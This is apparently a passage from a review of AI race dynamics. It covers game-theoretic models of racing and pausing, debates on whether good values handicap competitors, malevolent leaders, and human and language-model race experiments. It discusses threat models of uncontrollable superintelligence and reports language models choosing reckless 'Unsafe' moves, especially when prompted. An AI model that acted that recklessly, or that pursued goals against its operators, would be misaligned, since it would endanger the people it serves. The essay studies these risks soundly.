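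Restraint is also harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm deploys a model a year after building it, and its rival can't see the model until then. A firm that secretly ran at full speed for that year would be ahead by half a year of full-speed work when its rival found out. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, restraint would survive a lag of up to about one year if the danger were 5.5%, and nearly five years if it were 7%. Outside evaluators who could see unreleased models would shorten the lag. Openness is safer here than in Armstrong's close races because the firms can respond to what they see.

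### Waiting for the other side to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so once two firms have both stopped, they can keep their profits safely. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the annual danger equals the rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it continued alone. At that point, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

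That point can come very late. In one of the paper's examples, two rational, perfectly informed firms compete. Better technology raises profits by 30% a year, while the risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and keeps rising. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, they would stop after about a year, with a cumulative risk of 22%. If being ahead also wins customers, firms with equally good technology gain up to another 50% a year from continuing. They might then continue for three and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 78%.

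When firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, the situation becomes a war of attrition, in which each side hopes the other will give up first. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime, so each firm would rather stop second. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, but if it travels fast enough, they always stop eventually.

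Trust matters too, since a firm may suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with moderate trust the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. In the moderate case, detecting somewhat faster whether a rival has stopped can make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof before stopping itself. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

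### Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They conclude that this makes racing a mistake, because seeking that advantage would invite a preventive attack, leave little time to learn how to control the system, and let a few people overpower their own country's institutions.

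They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state choosing the row:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the payoffs in the two mixed cells. This version follows their text.) Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma:

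| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Race | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation. But the 11% figure depends on assuming that losing to a lone racer is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If a government valued that defeat at −50 instead of 0, it would need to be 86% confident that its rival would hold back. The payoff of 2 for racing alone may also be much too low, because a state whose rival has stopped has no need to hurry and could take years over safety.

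Katzke and Futerman's case for verification has a similar gap. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be an exception, because building it would require huge data centres that are distinct from most civilian ones and not yet part of the wider economy. But companies could build it in the same data centres where they train their commercial models.

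### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats the stakes as unknowns and calculates which values make a moratorium stable. Each of two states either races or pauses. The chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a disaster is worth −C to both states. σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. A state that races against an equally capable rival that pauses has an 82% chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 68% chance when σ is 0.2.

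A state should pause against an equally capable rival that also pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))/[2(1 − s)] − 1

and against one that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)/[2(1 − s)] − 1

where s is the safety of racing, 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ. These give the following results:

| W | σ | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
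| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is between the two values, the states may race or pause, depending on how much they trust each other. They have more reason to pause if winning brings a smaller advantage. Greater uncertainty also favours pausing, because hurrying then does less to improve a state's chances.

With unequal states, the leader may pause while the follower races. If W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but it lowers the overall risk of disaster to about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. A leader that fears disaster enough will choose to pause even if it is not benevolent.

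In this model, one of the two states still builds superintelligence after a "pause", but without any risk, so the pause is closer to a slow, safe race than a ban. σ also doesn't allow for the possibility that nobody can build it. The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new AI safety institutes, but none of these shows what C would be for a government deciding whether to pause. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

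### Why some models predict racing and others restraint

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse for a team than a bitter enemy winning safely. Making the same assumption in the moratorium model means setting C to zero, which leaves racing as the only stable outcome in every row of the table. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion, largely by assuming that a mutual race is almost as bad as surrender. Whether states can hold back from racing therefore depends heavily on what their governments fear most.

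Restraint also has to improve safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises by itself while the firms wait, and in the moratorium model, pausing removes all risk. In Gan's model, labs that hold back learn about safety more slowly, but half of their usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. If researchers can learn to control a powerful system only by building and studying it, a pause achieves less than any of these models assume.

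Finally, firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can deter each other from cheating because a firm that cheats faces a race afterwards. The threat works because a lead in that model brings extra profits but never lets the leader shut its rival down. If half a year's secret progress were enough for a decisive strategic advantage, the rival would find out too late to retaliate, so the threat would do little to deter cheating.

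## Whether good values are a handicap in competition

In the race models, caution slows an actor down, but having good aims is not a disadvantage in itself. However, most of these models end when somebody wins. If no lead becomes decisive and rivals keep competing for decades with powerful AI, good aims could become a handicap, because some goals may be easier to pursue than others.

### Copying a rival's methods

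In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) named the main reason to think good values are not a handicap. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. Christiano means flexible influence, which its holders can later use for whatever they want.

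The name comes from a proof about certain symmetrical board games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any move, then use the same method and win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no sure way to win.

Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups that each have as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, all hundred competitors should on average end up with equal shares, leaving people with 99% of the influence. The same reasoning applies if the rival is a would-be tyrant. A tyrant and a philanthropist both need chips, power stations, money and defences, and their plans only need to differ in how they use these resources afterwards.

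If the assumption holds, benevolent actors who start with most of the world's resources can keep most of them without taking over the world. It offers much less to a benevolent actor that starts with 1%, since an actor can't overtake a larger rival just by copying it. It also offers little protection if one competitor's lead becomes decisive before the others have time to copy.

### Where copying fails

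Christiano himself worries that safe AI may cost more. A developer that insists on an AI with particular aims may need extra research, testing and computing power, while a rival that accepts whatever aims emerge from training avoids the expense. AI researchers call this extra cost an alignment tax. The first developer can't copy its rival's cheaper method without giving up the aims it wanted the AI to serve.

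Some values may also be easier to pursue. A company that wants clicks can count them and train its AI to get more, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether people's lives are going well. An actor that cares about people also has to protect their air, food and health, while an opponent whose machines do all its work could release a pathogen and keep operating.

Christiano's third worry is that threats favour whoever fears disaster less. Suppose two governments dispute something worth 10 to each, and either can start a confrontation that might end in catastrophe. One counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 because it cares about everyone who would die, while the other cares only about its ruling family and counts it as a loss of 50. The caring government should give up the 10 rather than accept more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the selfish one will accept up to 20%. If the selfish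 government credibly threatens a confrontation with a 5% risk, the caring one does best to give in.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a cruder kind of threat, in which someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody ever carries out a threat. A policy of never giving in would leave others with little reason to threaten them, but only if others believed it, and a single test of the policy might lead to the threatened harm.

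In the comments below Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, argued that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, while an unaligned AI pursues its goals with all its ability. The user may not understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to approve copying it. Christiano replied that the user needn't choose each step. The user might ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, and the AI could then use everything a rival AI would know about which resources are useful. Dai suspected him of relying on narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI is safe and broad ones when arguing that it can compete. Christiano denied this, but there is a tension between the two, because the more freely an AI interprets its instructions, the less its user can do to catch a mistake.

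They also disagreed about how much it matters if people care less than their rivals about the distant future. Suppose people hold 80% of all resources but invest only half of that for the long term, while their rivals invest everything. People's share of long-term investment is then 40 out of 60, or 67%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss, after which the assumption would still hold. Dai answered that even a one-time loss might forfeit much of the future's potential value. Christiano was particularly worried that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

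### Rivals that want only to expand

In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete even if developers have solved alignment and the alignment tax is zero. He distinguished the work, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the work, the parents supply the values, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith expects AI to outperform biological humans at almost all work in the long run. Human values could still compete if equally capable AI systems worked for them.

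His hardest case is an actor that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He called such actors locusts, though by the end of the talk he regretted the label because it made them sound like pests. Suppose a benevolent civilisation and a locust one are both spreading between galaxies. The locusts burn each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1% faster. The benevolent civilisation wants galaxies for people to live in, so it can match that speed only by burning the galaxies it wants to settle.

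Many wasteful races don't have this feature. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would also need some matter left over to make them from, so it would gain from an agreement to expand more slowly. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help competitors make and enforce such agreements. Locusts wouldn't want one, because they want the consumption it would prevent.

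Locusts win only if burning resources makes them usefully faster and that speed lets them take what others would otherwise hold. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. Distances are so great that whoever arrives first might need few resources to hold a region against a much larger force. On that view, competing freely with locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. But the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack, and defence would then take a lot of resources. The commenter also worried about races to launch the first probes, because easy defence would protect whoever had spent the least time thinking about where to send them.

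A questioner pointed out that other value systems have handicaps too. A cruel ideology may have its own taboos, or a population it needs to protect. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could search all possible values for one that beats good ones, while a real competition might never produce it. But he answered that competition pushes toward such values. An actor that starts to value power for its own sake may become slightly better at getting it, and so gain influence over actors that value power only as a means.

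Good values could also be a handicap in more familiar ways. An actor that refuses to lie, exploit people or rule by terror can't use strategies that depend on doing so. Liberal societies have competed well despite such limits, but Carlsmith considers a hundred years of success weak evidence about all possible political systems.

Where agreement is impossible, Carlsmith thinks the remaining option is to stop locust-like actors from arising or growing. That might mean banning the creation of AI systems with such values, or limiting reproduction, space settlement and military build-ups. He finds this frightening, and compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. Any authority able to enforce those limits everywhere would closely resemble Bostrom's singleton, and might become tyrannical or stop all learning. Carlsmith still thinks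 the best futures probably require a good deal of this control. If he is right, benevolent actors have another reason to seek a decisive strategic advantage, even though the race for one could put a much worse actor in charge.

### How long a small handicap takes to matter

Suppose benevolent actors start with 80% of the world's resources and grow by 3% a year, while everyone else grows by 4%. After t years, the benevolent share is

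4/[4 + (1.04/1.03)ᵗ]

which gives:

| Year | Benevolent share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 50 | 71% |
| 143 | 50% |
| 300 | 18% |
| 500 | 3% |

A handicap of this size would hardly affect a race that ended within ten years, although the time spent on safety tests could still decide the winner. Over several centuries, benevolent actors would lose almost everything, even if no one attacked them.

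The result depends on how much growth takes place before the shares become fixed, so calendar time is a poor guide if AI speeds up growth. If both groups grew thirty times as fast, the benevolent group's resources would double about every nine months and the other group's about every seven, and the two would hold equal resources in less than five years. In this example, the benevolent group still holds two-thirds of the world's resources when the total has grown tenfold, but less than 2% when it has grown a billionfold. Growth on that scale is conceivable for a civilisation that collects most of the sun's energy.

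Good values could also be an advantage. Forethought notes that people who care about future generations may save more of their income. They might also have more children. If this made their resources grow by 4% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, their share would rise from 80% to 87% in 50 years. But a fanatic with a thousand-year plan would save too, and so would a billionaire who wanted to own as many galaxies as possible. The advantage of saving also builds up slowly, so it would make little difference if a winner fixed everyone's share soon after the race.

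### Who seeks power, and who gets it

Competition for power may also favor malevolent people. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on leaders who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without moral concern), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as the clearest examples. They cite research suggesting that such people may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because they often crave power and may be better at getting it.

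A craving for power alone would produce this result. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent in this sense, and they are five times as likely as others to seek high office but no better at winning it. They will make up about 5% of those who win it. If they are also twice as likely as others to succeed when they try, the figure rises to about 9%.

Althaus and Baumann cite findings that people with malevolent traits tend to take extreme risks and are more willing to use threats. A malevolent head of an AI project would therefore be more likely to ignore warning signs, and that carelessness might help the project win a race to powerful AI.

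Althaus and Baumann admit that their evidence has weaknesses. Researchers can't give personality tests to dead dictators, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule ended in disaster. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the worst atrocities better than leaders' character. They also list rulers who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, including Juan Carlos I of Spain, Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. These men are evidence that such systems don't always select the worst people, but several inherited power or were chosen by a predecessor, so they are weak evidence about who wins an open struggle.

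The best direct evidence on who gains power comes from ordinary workplaces. *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) followed 457 people in one study and 214 in another. They had taken personality tests as undergraduates or business students, and the researchers measured their power at work about 14 years later. The order matters because having power can itself make people behave worse.

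In two studies, selfish, combative and manipulative students gained no more power than kind ones. On a scale where 1 means a trait predicts power perfectly, disagreeableness scored 0.05 in one study and 0.02 in the other, both too small to distinguish from zero. Extraversion scored about 0.25 in both, which suggests the method could detect a real effect. Disagreeable people did no better in organisations with a combative culture, and moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable ones.

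Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people gained power by intimidating their colleagues more but lost it by being less generous, and that the two effects cancelled out. If the same balance held in AI companies, a ruthless manager would have no general advantage over a kind one. The study can't show whether it holds at the very top. Only about a third of those contacted took part in the larger study, and a few hundred graduates would include few people, if any, with the extreme traits that concern Althaus and Baumann. The researchers also measured people's power but not whether they wanted it. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly cover electoral politics, although he thought disagreeable politicians might also struggle to keep allies.

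### What being trusted is worth

Generosity helped Anderson's participants because power usually depends on other people's cooperation. A trustworthy AI developer could benefit for the same reason. Researchers might accept lower pay to work there, governments might share chips and intelligence with it, and rivals might see less reason to sabotage it. AI companies that present themselves as the responsible choice often make a version of this argument, and some political scientists make a related one about democracies at war.

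A trusted project could be slower than a ruthless one and still win more often, because it meets less resistance. Suppose the ruthless project has a 60% chance of taking the lead and the trusted one has a 40% chance. Other countries fear the ruthless project, so if it leads, they have a 50% chance of sabotaging it successfully, in which case the other project wins. If the trusted project leads, that chance is only 10%. The trusted project then wins 66% of the time (36% from cases where it leads and keeps its lead, plus 30% from cases where the ruthless project leads and is sabotaged).

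These benefits go to developers that others believe to be trustworthy, including some that aren't. Althaus and Baumann point out that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Strategy-stealing also lets a ruthless developer copy openness and generosity for as long as they help it. It loses its reason to keep up the act once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Good character is therefore a lasting advantage only if others can tell it from an imitation, or if keeping up the imitation hurts a ruthless actor more than it helps.

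An intelligent manipulator can lie on a personality test, so Althaus and Baumann suggest asking a person's colleagues and former associates instead. That would help most with someone who had already held some power and had chances to abuse it. Someone who had hidden their character for twenty years might still go undetected.

### If nobody can control the winning system

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think none of this affects the outcome. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* They argue that an AI doesn't get its preferences from whoever happens to be closest to it, and that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend. Engineers would normally need a lot of trial and error to solve such a problem, they say, but superintelligence leaves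 no room for error. They compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who had a well-understood reactor and a safety manual, though they neglected the manual.

The conclusion follows if the chance of controlling the AI is close to zero. Suppose a future under a benevolent winner is worth 100, a future under a selfish winner is worth 20, and a future in which nobody controls the AI is worth nothing. If either winner has a 50% chance of keeping control, replacing the selfish winner with the benevolent one is worth 40. If the chance is 1%, the replacement is worth only 0.8. A selfish winner with a 10% chance of control, worth 2, would then be better than a benevolent winner with a 1% chance, worth 1.

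Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim of "almost no chance of success" by describing how little engineers understand. This is a good reason to expect failures, but it doesn't by itself establish a probability of success, and neither does the Hugging Face incident.

Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it doesn't matter who wins once somebody has decided to finish the race, the character of the leading developers matters before that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares want the race to stop, and a leader that cares about everyone's survival is more likely to stop, publish evidence of danger or support a treaty than one that cares only about winning.

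Better alignment methods would make the winner's character matter more. Althaus and Baumann fear that a sadistic ruler with aligned AI could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to intervene. Suppose a benevolent future is worth 100, a sadistic one −100, and extinction 0. Making AI controllable would then raise the expected value of the race only if benevolent winners were more likely than sadistic ones.

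### Whether a dictator would come to choose well

A more hopeful argument for ignoring the winner's character is that any winner would eventually see what is best and do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought this was true even of a global dictator, but Forethought mostly rejects the idea.

The hope depends partly on advice. A dictator with superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, and could explore moral questions with the equivalent of millions of years of human thought. But this would help only if he wanted to know the answers. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A dictator could likewise tell his AI to assume that his religion is true or that his nation comes first, and the AI would then reason very well from that assumption.

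Wealth might help too, because someone who owns a galaxy can satisfy every ordinary selfish desire with a tiny part of it, so even a weak wish to do good might govern the rest. Forethought's figures on billionaires are discouraging, however. Their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that. Some selfish desires also have no limit. A ruler might want ever more shrines to himself, or more galaxies than his rival has.

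The remaining difficulty is about morality itself. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, the correct view may seem so strange that the dictator doesn't act on it even after learning it. If there are no such truths, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Two people who both want to maximize happiness could still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds should have them. Past moral progress is only weak evidence against these concerns. People with modern values naturally think history has moved in the right direction, and much progress happened because mistreated groups could protest, which a dictator's subjects might be unable to do.

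These arguments set a high standard, because Forethought is asking whether the future would achieve most of its potential value. A dictator might fall far short of that and still give everyone food, medicine and a long life. For people who mainly want to avoid a terrible outcome, it matters more whether he would stop being cruel. If he enjoys cruelty, better advice about ethics gives him no reason to stop.

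Forethought is more hopeful about trade among people with different values. If most people wanted a comfortable version of ordinary human life, they might be content with the Milky Way, while a minority with more unusual ideals used the other galaxies. Each side could get nearly everything it wanted. This works only if someone with good values has something to trade. If 1% of people would reflect well and act on their conclusions, a single ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of them. Ten rulers have about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a thousand are almost certain to. Trade is therefore much less promising if a single actor wins, unless that actor chooses to share power.

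### When every racer believes it is the good one

Someone who accepts these doubts about other people might conclude that they should win the race themselves, because if nobody else's values would ever come close to theirs, only their own power could secure the future they want. Forethought considers this argument for seeking power and rejects it as the main lesson. If moral reflection never leads people to similar values, one person can gain only a tiny share of the world's power and so can improve the future only slightly. If it does lead many people to similar values, the future could be far better, and helping humanity survive and make good decisions would achieve more than personal power. This reasoning is persuasive for an ordinary person but weaker for the head of a leading AI company or a major state, who might realistically hope for much more than a tiny share.

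Such a leader has to judge their own character, and so does everyone else in the race. Suppose five developers are each 90% sure that they are the most trustworthy of the five. At most one can be right, so no more than 20% of these judgements are correct. Each developer may still believe this honestly, because staff know their own intentions but see their rivals mainly through leaks and hostile news stories, and because people who thought the company untrustworthy may already have left.

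A developer learns very little from its own conviction that it is benevolent, since a self-deceived or malevolent rival would claim the same. Its willingness to accept limits is better evidence. If it lets outsiders inspect its systems, gives others the power to stop it and makes those arrangements hard to undo, it gives up some of what a tyrant would want most. It may also give up speed, and a developer convinced that only its own victory can save everyone will find that sacrifice the hardest to justify.

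## Laboratory experiments and wargames

Race models assume that competitors know what they want and reason well about how to get it. Researchers can test part of this assumption by paying people to race under simple rules. Wargames use more detailed scenarios and let players improvise. In both, much of the result may depend on the rules rather than on the players' choices.

### A race for two pounds

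*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a study by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the evolutionary model of how unsafe methods spread. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

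From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race should last nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. In every round, players also earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. Different pairs played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. If the maximum was 60% and the winner had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance of a setback was 30%. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

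In a nine-round race, a player could expect to earn these amounts:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

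The second row shows how tempting a little cheating is under these rules. One Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and because the risk depends on the share of Unsafe moves, one such move in nine rounds adds at most ten percentage points. The rival can respond with an Unsafe move of their own.

### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's attitude to risk to predict how they raced. They measured that attitude beforehand by offering six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

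Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That suggests a large enough change in risk does affect people's choices, but the groups differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in choices was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

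The other findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. The main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onward. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if their opponent had just played Unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%.

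Even this result depends on the statistical model. When the researchers used the kind of model they had preregistered, which allows some pairs to play Unsafe more often than others throughout, the estimate fell by about half and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, a player who was one step further ahead was less likely to play Unsafe, with the chance falling, for example, from 50% to 43%. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play it again.

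Trailing players also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the higher payment each round without risk. A real company that was hopelessly behind might do the same if an accident would harm only the leader, but it would have more reason for care if an accident could ruin its own business.

### Why the winners were less safe

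Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Are More Diverse* that winners of these races had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. That is about one and a half extra Unsafe moves in a race of average length.

The rules guarantee that the player who chooses Unsafe more often finishes ahead, because each player advances one step per round, plus half a step for choosing Unsafe. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careful team could still win by being more capable. In this experiment, all players have the same ability, luck doesn't affect progress, and safety work never saves time. The experiment therefore can't show whether careless developers beat careful ones in reality.

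It does show that many people will take the risk when the rules reward it this strongly. In the 90% group, a winner who had played Unsafe in 64% of rounds had a 58% chance of losing everything. Winning was still worth more on average than losing, since the loser of such a race would typically earn only 10 or 20 units. The experiment doesn't show whether people would accept similar odds with their lives at stake.

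The experiment provides even less evidence about benevolence. A setback hurt only the winner, so playing Safe protected a player's own money. A generous player might also have played Safe because it raised the rival's earnings and helped the rival win, but the researchers could not separate generosity from caution. To study benevolent winners, they could make a setback destroy a donation to charity and let the winner decide how to share the prize. They could then test whether people who shared generously won less often, and whether players slowed down to protect the charity.

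The sample is another limitation. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time. Those who finished were 28 on average and played for a few pounds. Heads of AI companies and governments face larger stakes, have advisers, and, unlike these players, can talk to their rivals.

### Earlier contests

In 2002, the economist Daniel Zizzo published an experiment in which players repeatedly ran a patent race under uncertainty. It is one of the few earlier studies of people in a race with many rounds, but a patent race lacks the danger of an AI race, where an accident by one side may harm everyone.

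Economists have run many more experiments on tournaments, where people compete to outperform each other for a prize. According to the review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner gets most of the prize. Their sex and whether they won earlier contests can also affect how much risk they take.

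This research is stronger evidence that followers gamble than the new experiment's regressions are. It agrees with the model by Stafford and colleagues, except that a follower in that model may hold back to avoid causing a disaster. Tournament players who lose a gamble usually lose only a prize they probably would not have won, so the tournament evidence can't show how often followers would hold back for that reason.

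### The same race with language models

AI systems may one day make many of the decisions in a race between their developers. Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sixty copies of each model played, each against another copy of the same model.

The models' averages varied much more than those of the human groups. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

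Players with similar averages can behave very differently. The researchers sorted the human and model players into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while nearly all the players run by GPT-5-nano fell into three and those run by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Opus played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so its 33% average reflects choices that changed with the risk. GPT-5-nano's average was low because it was cautious at every level of risk.

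Each model raced against itself, so these results don't show how a cautious model would do against a reckless one. The reckless one would usually win such a race anyway because of the rules.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension by asking 685 questions of a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and every question about the payoff from a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when working out the current state of the race, 22% when predicting what would happen after a move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff. When the researchers showed it the result of a calculation, its accuracy on such questions rose from 52% to 76%. Larger models may do much better, but the study doesn't establish this.

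Small changes in wording also affected play. The researchers presented the same rules to Qwen in eight different stories, with the options labelled P and Q instead of Safe and Unsafe. Six of the stories produced different play from a plain version of the game when P stood for Safe, but none did when Q stood for Safe. Qwen had failed a comprehension test for these versions, so its choices probably reflect confusion about the game at least as much as any attitude to risk.

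Direct instructions had the largest effect. In one set of races, each model's prompt described its company's executive as having one of six levels of risk tolerance. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. At least in this game, the person writing the instructions could make the same model cautious or reckless.

Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither result supports a simple rule that more competitors mean less safety, but the test was weak because it used only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

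Position mattered in these larger races too, but its effect depended on the instructions. With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When told that its executive liked risk, it played Unsafe in 50% of its decisions when last and 63% when leading. The higher rate among leaders may only reflect the fact that players that often choose Unsafe move ahead faster.

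### Intelligence Rising

In the wargame Intelligence Rising, participants play states such as the United States and China or AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They can negotiate, form alliances and respond to crises, unlike the players in the laboratory race.

Facilitators pooled their observations from 43 sessions of the game over four years. Racing tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and unexpected crises could change the direction of AI development. Company and government players also struggled to align their interests.

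These patterns fit the race models in which distrust undermines restraint. But the evidence is mostly the facilitators' own observations of games they help shape. They also run the exercise partly to teach people about the dangers of racing, so players may arrive expecting a race or work out that they are supposed to avoid one.

Playing a wargame more times doesn't show whether its rules match reality. If the rules give every attempt to steal a rival's AI a 50% chance of success, theft will look very important after 43 games, but nobody will have learned how often it works in reality. Repetition can show how differently people respond to the same situation. If officials, engineers and students all reach an agreement and then fail to enforce it, that is a reason to look closely at enforcement before a real negotiation.

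The game also assigns players their roles. A player who represents China may act out what they believe about China, and one who represents a company may act greedier than they would in its real boardroom. A win by a well-meaning team would therefore be weak evidence that well-meaning developers tend to win.

### An American government facing a crisis

RAND's exercises about AGI have no rival teams. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one exercise, Robot Insurgency. The participants all play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on security.

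In a series of RAND exercises about the period after AGI appears, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and presents a crisis that may also be a step toward much more powerful AI. The players discuss what the crisis means for the United States, consider options prepared by their staffs and recommend a response.

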